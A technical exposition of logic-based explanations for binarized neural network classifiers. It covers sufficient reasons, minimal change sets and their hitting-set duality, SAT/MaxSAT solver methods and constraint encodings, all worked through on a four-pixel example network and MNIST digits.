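A rule that holds with high probability is weaker than a sufficient reason. Of the eight images with a black x1, six get output 1, so "x1 is black" predicts the output with 75% accuracy but does not guarantee it. Anchor looks for rules of this type, and Shih and colleagues describe them as a probabilistic extension of PI-explanations, which hold with probability 1. In an image with 84 free pixels, a rule that is right 99% of the time still has about 2 × 10^23 exceptions. To measure the accuracy of such a rule on a binarized network, Narodytska and colleagues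 wrote the network, the rule and the prediction as one formula and used a program to estimate its number of solutions. Darwiche and Hirth report two terms for rules that differ from a sufficient reason. A rule is "optimistic" if it is only part of a sufficient reason, like {x1} here, and "pessimistic" if it contains a sufficient reason and more, like {x1, x2, x4}.

Shih and colleagues also define a "minimum-cardinality explanation", which is easy to confuse with the smallest sufficient reason. For a positive decision, it is a smallest set of active features that keeps the decision positive when all other features are inactive. For the image 1100, this set contains only x1, since the image 1000 still gets output 1. But x1 alone is not sufficient in the sense used here, because the image 1001 gets output 0.

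### Testing a set of pixels

One solver call tests whether a set S of pixels is sufficient. S is sufficient exactly when the network's clauses, the values of the pixels in S and the opposite label are unsatisfiable together.

The proof for {x1, x4} is short enough to follow by hand. Suppose x1 is black, x4 is white and the output is 0. Then at least two of the three hidden neurons do not fire.

- h1 already has two of the three true literals it needs, x1 and ¬x4, so it stays silent only if x2 is white and x3 is black.
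- h2 has the same two, so it stays silent only if x2 is black and x3 is white.
- h3 needs two black pixels and has one, so it stays silent only if x2 and x3 are both white.

No two of these conditions can hold together, so at most one neuron can be silent and the output cannot be 0. For {x1} alone, the solver would instead return 1001, the only image besides 1111 with a black x1 and output 0.

The guarantee covers only the label. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), a paper on logic-based explanations of a model's confidence, points out that two inputs covered by the same explanation can get the same label with very different confidence. In the four-pixel network, for example, four images have a black x1 and a white x4. In three of them, two hidden neurons fire and label 1 beats label 0 by 2 points. In the fourth, 1110, all three hidden neurons fire and label 1 wins by 6 points.

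### Removing pixels one at a time

Ignatiev and colleagues compute a sufficient reason in 2018 by starting from the whole image, which is always sufficient, and deleting what they can:

1. Take a pixel that has not had its turn, and test whether the current set is still sufficient without it.
2. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", remove the pixel for good. Otherwise keep it for good.
3. Stop when every pixel has had its turn.

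This takes one solver call per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST digit. It also shows that every decision has at least one sufficient reason, since the procedure always ends with one. (For a network that gave every image the same label, it would be the empty set.)

One pass is enough, because a pixel that was needed when the algorithm tested it is still needed after later deletions. A sufficient set stays sufficient when we add pixels to it, because fixing more pixels leaves fewer images to consider. Suppose the algorithm kept pixel p because the current set C was not sufficient without p. The final set S is contained in C, so C without p contains S without p. If S without p were sufficient, C without p would be sufficient too, but the test showed that it is not.

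The same fact means we only need to test removing single pixels. If S keeps the guarantee without some group of pixels, it also keeps it without any one pixel from that group. Marques-Silva notes that this observation underlies the algorithms for many kinds of classifier. Without it, proving that a set of 500 pixels is minimal would mean checking 2^500 subsets instead of 500.

The calls differ only in which pixel values they include. Modern solvers can take these values as assumptions, which are literals that hold for a single call. The solver then needs to load the network's clauses only once, and the clauses it learns in one call remain valid in the next.

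### Saving solver calls

When a solver returns "unsatisfiable", it can also report which assumptions it used in the contradiction. This list, called an unsatisfiable core, is a sufficient set, so we can drop all the pixels outside it at once. Suppose we fix all four pixels of 1100 and require output 0. The solver might derive that black x1, black x2 and white x4 make h1 fire, that black x1 and x2 make h3 fire, and that two firing neurons give output 1. The core is then {x1, x2, x4}, so we can drop x3 without testing it separately. On a large image, one solver call whose core leaves out 300 pixels replaces 300 separate calls.

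A core usually needs further reduction, because it depends on which proof the solver found. Here x2 is unnecessary because {x1, x4} is sufficient, but proving this also requires reasoning about h2. The deletion algorithm therefore still has to test each pixel in the core.

Divide-and-conquer search removes pixels in blocks. It tests whether the set is still sufficient without, for example, half of its pixels. If it is, a single solver call removes the whole block. If not, the search splits the block and tries smaller pieces. The best-known method of this type is QuickXplain, which Junker published in 2004. For n pixels and a reason of size k, it needs at most about 2k·log2(n/k) + 2k calls. This is an improvement over deleting pixels one at a time when most of the image is dispensable. With 784 pixels and a reason of 50, the bound is about 500 calls, compared with 784 for plain deletion. But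 the reasons that Ignatiev and colleagues found for MNIST digits in 2018 contained 64% of the pixels on average, or about 500. For a reason of that size, the bound is about 1,650 calls, so in the worst case QuickXplain needs more calls than plain deletion.

### The match with minimal unsatisfiable subsets

When work on explanations began, SAT researchers already had tools for an equivalent problem: finding which requirements in a contradictory set clash. The usual answer is a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS), which *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) defines as an unsatisfiable set of clauses in which every strict subset is satisfiable.

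To apply this to an image, we divide the clauses into two groups. The hard clauses, which must always hold, describe the network and require the opposite label. The soft clauses, which the solver may drop, give the image's pixel values, with one single-literal clause per pixel. For the image 1100, the soft clauses are x1, x2, ¬x3 and ¬x4. The hard and soft clauses together are contradictory because the network does not give this image the opposite label.

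With this division, an MUS is a set of soft clauses that contradicts the hard clauses, while no proper subset of it does. By the test above, a set of pixel values contradicts the hard clauses exactly when it is sufficient. The MUSes of the formula are therefore the minimal sufficient sets, which are exactly the sufficient reasons for the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues state this result for classifiers in general in their 2020 paper, and Boumazouza and colleagues use it to find sufficient reasons entirely with existing MUS tools.

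The division into hard and soft clauses is essential. Consider these three clauses of the four-pixel network, where o is the output:

(¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x4 ∨ h1) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ h3) ∧ (¬h1 ∨ ¬h3 ∨ o)

Together with ¬o and the pixel values x1, x2 and ¬x4, they form an unsatisfiable set that becomes satisfiable if any clause is removed. A tool that treated all clauses alike could return this set, whose pixels are {x1, x2, x4}. But x2 is needed only because the set omits the clauses of h2. When the whole network is included as hard clauses, x2 is unnecessary.

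### Ten labels instead of two

For a network that classifies all ten digits, we change only the opposite-label condition, which now requires that "3" lose at least one of its nine pairwise comparisons. We can also give the solver nine separate queries, one for each rival digit, each using only one comparison from the output layer. The set is sufficient if all nine queries are unsatisfiable.

In a network that classifies ten digits, a sufficient reason for "3" must rule out the other nine. A set of pixels that guarantees "3" also guarantees "not an 8", so every sufficient reason for "3" contains one for "not an 8", usually with fewer pixels. Someone who only wants to know why the network did not read an 8 can therefore look for a sufficient reason for "not an 8" instead.

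### The order of deletion

The sufficient reason the algorithm returns depends on the order in which it tries the pixels. Here are two runs on the image 1100, one with x4 first and one with x4 last.

| Run | Pixel tried | Set tested | Solver's answer | Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x4 first | x4 | x1, x2, x3 | unsatisfiable | removed |
| | x1 | x2, x3 | satisfiable (0100) | kept |
| | x2 | x1, x3 | satisfiable (1001) | kept |
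| | x3 | x1, x2 | satisfiable (1111) | kept |
| x4 last | x1 | x2, x3, x4 | satisfiable (0100) | kept |
| | x2 | x1, x3, x4 | unsatisfiable | removed |
| | x3 | x1, x4 | unsatisfiable | removed |
| | x4 | x1 | satisfiable (1001) | kept |

The first run ends with {x1, x2, x3} and the second with {x1, x4}. Both results are minimal, although they differ in size. Of the 24 possible orders, the eight that try x4 before both x2 and x3 give the larger reason, and the other 16 give the smaller one. For any image, the algorithm returns any given sufficient reason if it tries all the pixels outside that reason first.

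A pixel can be relevant even if the returned reason omits it. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if at least one sufficient reason contains it. By this definition, all four pixels of 1100 are relevant, including x2 and x3, which the second run removed. In the image 1110, x2 and x3 are equal, so {x1, x4} is the only sufficient reason, and x2 and x3 are irrelevant. The algorithm can return {x1, x4} for both images, so its output alone does not show whether x2 and x3 are relevant.

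The order in which the algorithm tries pixels affects which ones it keeps. Ignatiev and colleagues tested three orders on the same network and the same two real digits, a 1 and a 3. When the algorithm went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it removed the top of each image and kept the bottom. Early pixels are easy to remove because nearly all the others are still fixed, so the pixels needed to guarantee the decision tend to come later. When the algorithm tried pixels far from the centre first, the reasons gathered around the middle of the image. Trying the dark background first gave a third result.

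### Is the choice arbitrary?

An explanation can move from the bottom of the digit to the middle when the programmer changes a loop, so a critic can fairly object that it reveals little about the network. Ignatiev and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the reason at the bottom of the image is logically correct but may give users no useful hint about why the network assigned the label. Marques-Silva replies that the different results are all valid reasons and can coexist. That is true, whereas when heat maps conflict, at least one may be wrong. But the reply helps only readers who know that other reasons exist, and it is a mistake to think a single reason shows which part of the image the network relied on.

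One remedy is to compute all the reasons. Darwiche and Hirth join them with "or" and call the result the complete reason. For 1100 it is x1 ∧ (¬x4 ∨ (x2 ∧ ¬x3)). They reserve the word "because" for decisions with only one sufficient reason. Under this rule, we can say that the network outputs 1 for 1110 because x1 is black and x4 is white, but for 1100 that is only one of two reasons. Computing all reasons is often practical for tables with few features. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every reason for each input in six datasets, using models made of many decision trees, and found averages between 1.8 and 59.2 reasons per input. The list may still be too long to use. Shih and colleagues found 30 reasons for one decision by a classifier that guessed a US Congressman's party from 16 votes.

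Another remedy is to ask for the smallest reason, which for 1100 is {x1, x4}. This removes the dependence on order unless several reasons tie for smallest, as two of the Congressman's 30 reasons do at nine votes each. The smallest reasons are often only modestly shorter. In the 2018 experiments of Ignatiev and colleagues, minimal reasons for similar voting data had 4.6 features on average and smallest ones 3.5; on a breast-cancer dataset the averages were 5.2 and 4.9. The smallest reason is also much harder to compute, and the program found none for MNIST within an hour. For linear classifiers, which make a decision from one weighted sum, *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives a fast greedy algorithm that always finds a smallest reason. No such algorithm is available for networks with hidden layers, but *Formally Explaining Neural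 Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) describes a method that uses minimal change sets and is often faster than a direct search.

A third remedy is to report only the pixels common to all reasons. A pixel p belongs to every reason exactly when flipping it alone changes the label. If the flip changes the label, no set without p is sufficient. If it does not, the other pixels together are sufficient, so they contain a reason without p. Running the network 784 times, with one pixel flipped each time, therefore finds all the common pixels without a solver, even when there are too many reasons to list. However, there may be no common pixels, and any that exist may not be sufficient, as with x1 in 1100.

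All three remedies fail even for a single neuron that fires when at least 407 of 784 pixels agree with its weights, given an image in which 500 agree. Any 407 of those 500 pixels form a sufficient reason, so there are more than 10^102 reasons. They are all the same size, so choosing the smallest doesn't narrow them down, and no pixel is common to all of them. Yet one sentence states the complete reason: at least 407 of these 500 pixels keep their values. That sentence explains this neuron's decision better than any individual reason does.

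## Counterfactuals: minimal pixel changes that flip the decision

The formal version of a counterfactual explanation is a minimal change set: flipping all of its pixels changes the label, and flipping only some of them does not. Write v^C for the image v with every pixel in the set C flipped. Then C is a minimal change set when

f(v^C) ≠ f(v), and f(v^D) = f(v) for every smaller set D inside C

A smallest change set is one with the fewest pixels of all.

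The four-pixel network outputs 1 for the earlier image 1100. One minimal change set is {x1}, since the output is 0 whenever x1 is white. No other minimal change set can contain x1, so any others can include only pixels from x2, x3 and x4.

| Pixels flipped | New image | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x2 | 1000 | 1 |
| x3 | 1110 | 1 |
| x4 | 1101 | 1 |
| x2, x3 | 1010 | 1 |
| x2, x4 | 1001 | 0 |
| x3, x4 | 1111 | 0 |
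| x2, x3, x4 | 1011 | 1 |

The other two are therefore {x2, x4} and {x3, x4}, and {x1} is the smallest. In the last row, flipping x3 as well as x2 and x4 returns the output to 1, because x2 and x3 differ again. So an extra flip can reverse a change in the decision, whereas a sufficient set always stays sufficient when pixels are added.

### Freeing pixels and flipping them

Solver-based methods get around this problem by freeing pixels instead of flipping them. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives the usual definition: a minimal set of features that is enough to change the prediction if those features may take any values. In symbols, C allows a change when

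there is an image x with xi = vi for all i outside C and f(x) ≠ f(v)

If freeing a set of pixels allows the decision to change, freeing more pixels still allows it. For the input 1100, freeing {x2, x3, x4} allows a change because the solver can flip x2 and x4 and keep x3 fixed.

For features with many values, this definition specifies which ones to change but not their new values, whereas for black-and-white pixels it specifies both. Suppose C is a minimal set of pixels that allows the decision to change, and x is an image that shows this. If some pixel in C had the same colour in x as in v, we could remove that pixel from C and x would still be an example, so C would not be minimal. So x flips every pixel in C, and the minimal sets are the same under both definitions.

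The definitions differ when we test whether a set is minimal. The network outputs 0 for the image 0101. Flipping x1, x2 and x3 gives 1011, with output 1, and reversing any one of those flips returns the output to 0. A program that only tests single reversals would report that all three flips are necessary. But flipping x1 alone gives 1101, which also has output 1. A program that frees pixels avoids this mistake because the solver can still reach output 1 with x3 fixed and x1 and x2 free, so x3 is unnecessary.

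### The match with minimal correction subsets

The contradictory hard and soft clauses that give sufficient reasons also give sets of pixels to change. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a minimal set of soft clauses whose removal ends the contradiction.

Removing the soft clause for a pixel lets that pixel change. The remaining clauses are satisfiable exactly when some image keeps all the other pixels and gets the opposite label. This is the definition of a set that allows a change, so the MCSes are the minimal change sets. Ignatiev and colleagues stated this for classifiers in general in 2020, and Boumazouza and colleagues use it to get counterfactuals from an existing MCS program. For 1100, if we remove the soft clause x1, the assignment 0100 satisfies the remaining clauses.

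To find one minimal change set, we can run the deletion algorithm for sufficient reasons in reverse. We start with every pixel free and restore the original colours one at a time, as long as the opposite label remains possible. For 1100, going from x1 to x4, we can fix x1 because 1001 has output 0, and then x2 because 1111 does too. Fixing either x3 or x4 as well would force output 1, so both stay free and the result is {x3, x4}. Going from x4 to x1 instead gives {x1}.

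Each image the solver returns also saves work, because we can immediately fix every pixel whose colour matches the original. If the solver finds an "8" that differs from our 3 in 40 pixels, at most 40 pixels still need testing.

### Finding the smallest change

A minimal change set can be much larger than the smallest one. To find the smallest, we can limit the number of flips to k and use the solver to look for an image with the opposite label. Flips need no new variables, since the literal ¬x1 already means "x1 has changed" when x1 was black. The limit is a cardinality constraint on 784 such literals. For k = 10, Sinz's sequential counter adds 7,830 auxiliary variables and about 16,400 clauses, far fewer than the encoding of a single large neuron adds.

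If the solver returns an image, we lower k, and if it returns "unsatisfiable", we raise k. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, use such a search to test networks and note that it also yields counterfactuals. They start with a small limit, double it until the proof fails, and then repeatedly halve the remaining gap. If the smallest change had 11 pixels, the search could go like this:

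| Limit k | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite label possible? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

The image found at k = 11 shows that 11 flips are enough, and the "unsatisfiable" answer at k = 10 rules out every change of 10 flips or fewer, so the minimum is 11. If time runs out, the minimum is still known to be greater than the largest limit the solver has ruled out and no greater than the number of flips in the best image found so far.

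For very small changes we don't need a solver. There are about 80 million ways to flip up to three of 784 pixels, and the PiC-BNN chip described earlier could try them all in under two and a half minutes. Trying every combination of up to five flips would take it about 50 days.

The alternative is to give the whole problem to a partial MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the hard clauses and as many soft clauses as possible. Keeping the most pixel values means flipping the fewest pixels, so the optimum is a smallest change set.

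Many MaxSAT solvers prove optimality by collecting unsatisfiable cores. Here, each core is a sufficient set, so changing the label requires flipping at least one of its pixels. If five sufficient sets share no pixels, at least five flips are necessary. When cores overlap, the solver combines them with counting constraints to get a stronger bound. It stops when the bound equals the number of flips in the best image found so far.

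*BNN verification dataset for Max-SAT Evaluation 2020* (Sakai, 2023) reports results for finding minimal pixel changes using exact encodings of MNIST networks. The formulas averaged 1.8 million variables and 132 million clauses. The competition organizers chose five of them, and the best solver found the optimum for each in 84 seconds to 37 minutes, although Sakai had expected such formulas to be too large to solve.

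These experiments minimized the largest change in any pixel's grey level, not the number of flipped pixels. The largest change was between 1 and 4 grey levels out of 255, but changing many pixels by one level can flip all those next to the black-white threshold. Sakai's encoding can also minimize the number of flips, by giving every soft clause the same weight. The competition didn't test this, so we can't use its running times to estimate how long it would take to find the smallest set of flips.

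In theory, the smallest change set is easier to find than the smallest sufficient reason, though both are hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarizes earlier results showing that, for neural networks, finding the smallest change is NP-hard, while finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for a class that most researchers believe is harder. The difference arises because we can check a proposed set of flips by running the network once, but to check a sufficient set we have to show that no way of filling in the other pixels changes the decision, which is itself a problem for a solver.

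A binary search for the smallest number of pixel changes, from 1 to 784, takes about 10 solver calls, while every known algorithm for finding a sufficient reason needs, in the worst case, a number of calls proportional to the number of pixels, as Ignatiev and colleagues point out. But the search may still take longer, because a single call with a limit just below that smallest number can be very slow.

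### Any other label, or a particular one

With ten digits, we can ask what would stop the network from classifying an image as "3", or what would make it classify the image as "8". Ignatiev and colleagues call the answers basic and targeted contrastive explanations, respectively. A basic explanation uses the same condition as before, that "3" loses at least one comparison, while a targeted one requires "8" to win all its comparisons.

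The smallest change that produces any other label is the smallest of the nine targeted changes. But a minimal change that produces an "8" may not be minimal for changing the label at all. Suppose flipping five pixels turns the 3 into a 5, and flipping two more turns it into an 8. All seven flips may be necessary to produce an "8", although the first five are enough to stop the network from classifying the image as a "3". Someone who asks why the network did not classify the image as an "8" needs the seven-pixel change.

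We can cover all nine alternative labels by solving nine problems or by letting the solver choose the new label within one problem. Kim and Luedtke compared these approaches on grey-scale MNIST networks, using an integer programming solver. They measured a change as the sum of the changes in all pixels, where changing one pixel from black to white counts as 1. On their largest network, with four hidden layers, solving nine separate problems proved that changes up to 0.64 on average do not change the label, and solving the single problem raised this to 2.17. Each test had an hour in total. Adding constraints derived layer by layer raised the figure to 3.88. These figures are averages over ten images, and they are only lower bounds on the smallest change that flips the label, because the search treats a timeout as a failed proof.

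### Why each kind of explanation determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. Sufficient reasons and minimal change sets determine each other in the following way:

- The sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal change sets.
- The minimal change sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

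This duality comes from Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, a way to find the faulty parts of a device from sets of parts that cannot all be working. Ignatiev and colleagues applied it to classifiers in 2020. The proof is short for black-and-white images.

A set S of pixels is sufficient exactly when it shares a pixel with every minimal change set. If S shares no pixel with some minimal change set C, flipping C changes the label while leaving S fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some image agrees with v on S but gets a different label. Flipping the pixels where that image differs from v changes the label, so those pixels contain a minimal change set, which shares no pixel with S. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the minimal change sets, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets.

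The other half works the same way. If C shares no pixels with some sufficient reason, freeing C leaves that reason in place, so the label cannot change. Conversely, if freeing C cannot change the label, the pixels outside C form a sufficient set, which contains a sufficient reason that shares no pixels with C. So freeing C can change the label exactly when C includes at least one pixel from every sufficient reason. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) extends the duality to inputs with missing values, using a similar pair of lemmas.

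For 1100, a set that intersects {x1}, {x2, x4} and {x3, x4} must contain x1 and either x4 or both x2 and x3. The minimal such sets are {x1, x4} and {x1, x2, x3}, the two sufficient reasons found earlier. Conversely, a set that intersects both sufficient reasons must contain either x1, or x4 together with x2 or x3. The minimal such sets are {x1}, {x2, x4} and {x3, x4}.

The duality also holds for the single neuron that needs 407 agreeing pixels and has 500. Its sufficient reasons are all the sets of 407 agreeing pixels, and its minimal change sets are all the sets of 94 agreeing pixels, since flipping 94 leaves 406. Every sufficient reason shares at least one pixel with every minimal change set, because only 93 agreeing pixels lie outside each sufficient reason.

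It follows, as Marques-Silva states in a separate result, that a pixel belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal change set. With more than two labels, the theorem's change sets must include changes to any other label. Changes to "8" specifically pair with the sufficient reasons for "not an 8", because we can apply the theorem to the two-label function that indicates whether the network outputs "8".

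### Listing both kinds

To list all minimal change sets, we find one, add a clause that forbids flipping all of its pixels together, and repeat until the formula is unsatisfiable. For 1100, the three added clauses are

x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ ¬x4) ∧ (¬x3 ∨ ¬x4)

Multiplying this out gives x1 ∧ (¬x4 ∨ (x2 ∧ ¬x3)), which is the complete reason from the previous section. The duality connects two ways of writing this formula, as an "and" of clauses that lists the change sets and as an "or" of conjunctions that lists the sufficient reasons.

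Waiting for all the change sets before computing any reason can take too long. A better algorithm, which Ignatiev and colleagues adapted from work on contradictory formulas, finds both kinds together:

1. Find a minimal hitting set of the change sets known so far that does not contain a known reason. If there is none, stop.
2. Test with the solver whether this candidate is sufficient.
3. If it is, record it as a sufficient reason. If not, reduce the differences between the solver's image and the original to a minimal change set, and record that.

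A candidate that passes the test is automatically minimal. Dropping any of its pixels would make it miss a known change set, so the smaller set could not be sufficient. For 1100, a run could look like this, with the smallest available candidate each time:

| Candidate | Solver's answer | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| no pixels | satisfiable (0000) | change set {x1} |
| x1 | satisfiable (1001) | change set {x2, x4} |
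| x1, x2 | satisfiable (1111) | change set {x3, x4} |
| x1, x4 | unsatisfiable | sufficient reason {x1, x4} |
| x1, x2, x3 | unsatisfiable | sufficient reason {x1, x2, x3} |

No candidate remains, so both lists are complete. In the first row, 0000 differs from 1100 in x1 and x2, but flipping x1 alone is enough to change the decision.

If every candidate is as small as possible, the first one to pass is also a smallest sufficient reason. Any sufficient set must contain at least one pixel from each known change set, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest hitting set. If we only want one smallest sufficient reason, we can stop after the fourth row. If the search runs out of time, the size of the last candidate is a proven lower bound on the size of every sufficient reason.

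In the test on six tabular datasets mentioned earlier, Ignatiev and colleagues also listed every change set. The average number per input ranged from 2.0 to 66.8 across the datasets, and in each dataset it was slightly higher than the number of reasons. The change sets were generally smaller than the reasons, with 1.4 to 3.6 features on average, and many had only one. The researchers suggest that users may prefer change sets because they are smaller.

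Boumazouza and colleagues found tens of thousands of change sets per digit image, even for simplified copies of their networks. The single-neuron example shows that the number of change sets can make the search for a smallest sufficient reason infeasible. The algorithm can rule out a set of 406 of the 500 agreeing pixels only after finding a change set among the other 94, and the only one is all 94. It would therefore have to collect every change set, more than 10^103 of them, before trying a set of 407.

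### Attacks from the same query

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) searched for such inputs with an integer program. It maximizes the score of a target label minus the score of the current one, subject to a fixed limit on how much the input can change. A different objective allows any wrong label. The exact program soon became too slow as the networks and the limit grew, so they also developed a faster method that doesn't guarantee an optimal solution.

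The query for an adversarial attack is nearly the same as the one for a counterfactual, except that an attacker can include unnecessary changes as long as they fit the budget. Removing those changes leaves a minimal change set. Each misleading image that the solver found in the robustness test by Narodytska and colleagues, described earlier, therefore contains a minimal change set among its flipped pixels.

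For black-and-white images, the size of the smallest change set is also a standard measure of robustness. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) defines the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of pixel flips that changes the label. *BDD4BNN* (2021) measures the largest number of flips that can never change the label, whichever pixels are chosen. For one test image, that number was 1, 2, 3 and 6 on four different BNNs, so the smallest change sets contained 2, 3, 4 and 7 pixels.

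Tools that search for adversarial examples can also test whether a set of pixels is sufficient. We freeze those pixels and let the tool change only the others. If it proves that no adversarial example exists, the set is sufficient. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) develops this idea, which lets explanation methods benefit from faster robustness tools. The tool has to be exact, however, because failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists.

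An attack that turns a 3 into an "8" with three scattered dots shows that the network's decision depends on those dots, although it doesn't show a person what makes an 8. This can be useful for finding shortcuts that a model has learned. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model of 100 decision trees to distinguish real MNIST digits from digits made by an image generator. For a real 6, changing any one of a number of pixels near the edge of the image was enough to change the label. Together, these one-pixel attacks reveal that the classifier had learned to rely on the few grey pixels that the generator often left near the edge.

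SHAP's heat map had marked some of the same edge pixels as important, but it did not show why they mattered. Across 100 images, the pixels in the 100 smallest change sets made up about 7% of the image but included 40% of the same number of top-ranked SHAP pixels.

A change set looks like an explanation if a person agrees with the new label, and like an attack otherwise. If the flips close the left side of the 3, most people would call the result an 8. The formula does not encode how people read digits, so a solver that only minimizes the number of flips may return scattered dots instead of closed curves.

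### Plausible and achievable changes

Counterfactuals are also popular for decisions about people, such as loans, where an applicant wants to know what to do differently. The explanation has to suggest something the applicant can do, which might include reducing a debt. A minimal change set can include impossible changes, such as becoming younger, unless we add constraints to exclude them.

We can rule out changes to a feature by making its soft clause hard. If x1 in the image 1100 cannot change, the minimal change sets are {x2, x4} and {x3, x4}, and the sufficient reasons shrink to {x4} and {x2, x3}. We can also prefer some changes over others by giving the soft clauses different weights. The MaxSAT solver then minimizes the total weight of the flipped features instead of the number of flips.

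We can also restrict which images count as possible. Suppose the four-pixel camera only produces images with exactly two black pixels. Then flipping x1 alone no longer counts, because 0100 has only one black pixel. The minimal change sets become {x1, x3}, {x1, x4} and {x2, x4}, so the smallest change grows from one pixel to two. The sufficient reasons also change, to {x1, x2}, {x1, x4} and {x3, x4}. Fixing x1 and x2 is now enough because both are black, so the other two pixels must be white. The duality between sufficient reasons and change sets still holds.

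For real digits, the restriction is hard to write down because "looks like handwriting" has no formula as simple as the single cardinality constraint for "exactly two black pixels". A rough substitute, such as allowing flips only next to existing ink, would rule out isolated dots far from the digit but could also rule out sensible changes.

### Nearest counterfactuals for ordinary networks

Most counterfactual tools search for a nearby input with a different label but do not prove that it is the nearest. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) compared three of them with minimal change sets computed by a solver. Wachter's method uses numerical optimization to balance closeness to the original input against the desired prediction. Growing Spheres samples points at increasing distances from the input. DiCE, in the version tested, makes random changes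 and then tries to remove unnecessary ones. The test used 3,755 predictions on 21 tabular datasets. The networks were conventional but very small, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons.

| Method | Valid counterfactuals | Average number of features changed | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 27.6 |
| Wachter | 3,357 | 20.1 | 4.2 |
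| Minimal change set | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Wachter's method, which minimizes the total size of the changes instead of their number. For black-and-white pixels the two measures are the same. DiCE did about as well as the solver, and in 20% of cases it changed fewer features. This is possible because the solver's sets were minimal, meaning that no change could be dropped, but not necessarily the smallest. The solver's advantage over DiCE in this test is therefore its proof of minimality. Tests on networks of this size don't show whether the solver would still be fast on images.

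The same paper also addresses a weakness of all these methods, including minimal change sets. Each guarantees the new label for only one changed input. If another pixel also changes, the old label may return, as it did for 1100 when x3 flipped along with x2 and x4. To prevent this, the researchers compute a sufficient reason for the changed input that contains all the changed features. They prove that one always exists, and the deletion algorithm finds it by testing only the other features.

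Flipping x2 and x4 in 1100, for example, gives 1001. The set {x2, x3, x4} is a sufficient reason for the output of 0 on 1001, so the full explanation is to turn x2 white and x4 black and keep x3 white, while x1 can be either colour. In the tests on conventional networks, an average of 17% of the features could vary freely like x1. In 22% of cases none could, so the guarantee covered only a single input.

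## Choosing the constraint encoding and the solver

Computing one sufficient reason for a digit can take hundreds of solver calls. Each call involves the same statements, one per neuron, that at least k of n literals are true. The encoding of these statements can change the running time by a factor of several thousand. It also affects whether the solver can return cores, which speed up the search for sufficient reasons; optima, which are needed to find smallest change sets; and proofs, which are needed to check an explanation without trusting the solver.

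### Ways to write one neuron

For the neuron that needs 407 of its 784 literals to be true, listing the cases takes more than 10^234 clauses, while the sequential counter takes 1.3 million.

A cardinality network sorts the literals instead of keeping a running total. It is built from comparators, each of which takes two truth values and outputs their "or" followed by their "and", which moves a true value ahead of a false one. After enough comparators, all the true values are at the front, and the neuron fires exactly when the 407th value in the sorted list is true. A standard sorting circuit for 1,024 inputs has 24,063 comparators, so this neuron needs fewer than 50,000 auxiliary variables and 150,000 clauses. Jia and Rinard give the growth rate as n log² k, compared with n × k for the sequential counter.

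The remaining methods do without clauses. A pseudo-Boolean constraint is a linear inequality over literals with whole-number coefficients, and two of them describe any neuron. If s is the number of true literals and y is the neuron's output, they are

s ≥ k·y

s ≤ k − 1 + (n − k + 1)·y

When y is 1, the upper line requires at least k true literals and the lower line allows up to n. When y is 0, the upper line requires none and the lower line allows at most k − 1. For h1, the two lines are s ≥ 3·h1 and s ≤ 2 + 2·h1.

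Integer programming solvers accept the same two inequalities, but they start by letting each variable take any value between 0 and 1. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a SAT solver with procedures for arithmetic, so we can write the neuron as a sum of 0/1 integers. A native solver stores the literals, the threshold and the output as one constraint and does the counting itself.

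| Method | Size for 407 of 784 | Inference from one neuron | Cores | Optima | Checkable proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed cases | over 10^234 clauses | complete | yes | with MaxSAT | yes |
| Sequential counter | 1.3 million clauses | complete | yes | with MaxSAT | yes |
| Cardinality network | under 150,000 clauses | complete | yes | with MaxSAT | yes |
| Pseudo-Boolean | 2 inequalities | complete | yes | yes | yes, but slow to check |
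| Integer programming | 2 inequalities | bounds, including fractional ones | some solvers | yes | rarely |
| SMT over integers | 1 sum | depends on the arithmetic procedure | yes | some solvers | solver-specific |
| Native constraint | 1 constraint | complete | yes | by repeated calls | since 2025 |

Clauses make the formula larger, but they are still useful because most existing programs for MUSes, MCSes and MaxSAT accept only clauses. Using these tools unchanged, as Boumazouza and colleagues did, requires the larger formula.

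### What follows from part of an image

"Complete" in the table means that the solver finds every value that a single neuron forces, without guessing. Four rules are enough for this:

- If k literals are true, the neuron fires.
- If n − k + 1 literals are false, it stays silent.
- If it fires and n − k literals are false, the others are true.
- If it stays silent and k − 1 literals are true, the others are false.

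The proof that {x1, x4} is sufficient for the image 1100 uses these rules in both directions. We fix x1 as black and x4 as white and require output 0, so at most one hidden neuron can fire. No rule applies yet, because h1 and h2 each have two true literals and need three, and h3 has one and needs two. The solver therefore has to guess a pixel's color, say that x2 is black. Then h1 has three true literals and h3 has two, so both fire, which contradicts output 0. The solver records that x2 must be white. Now h2 has three true literals and fires, so h1 and h3 must not fire. Because x1 is black, h3 doesn't fire only if x3 is white. But then h1 has three true literals and fires, and this contradiction completes the proof.

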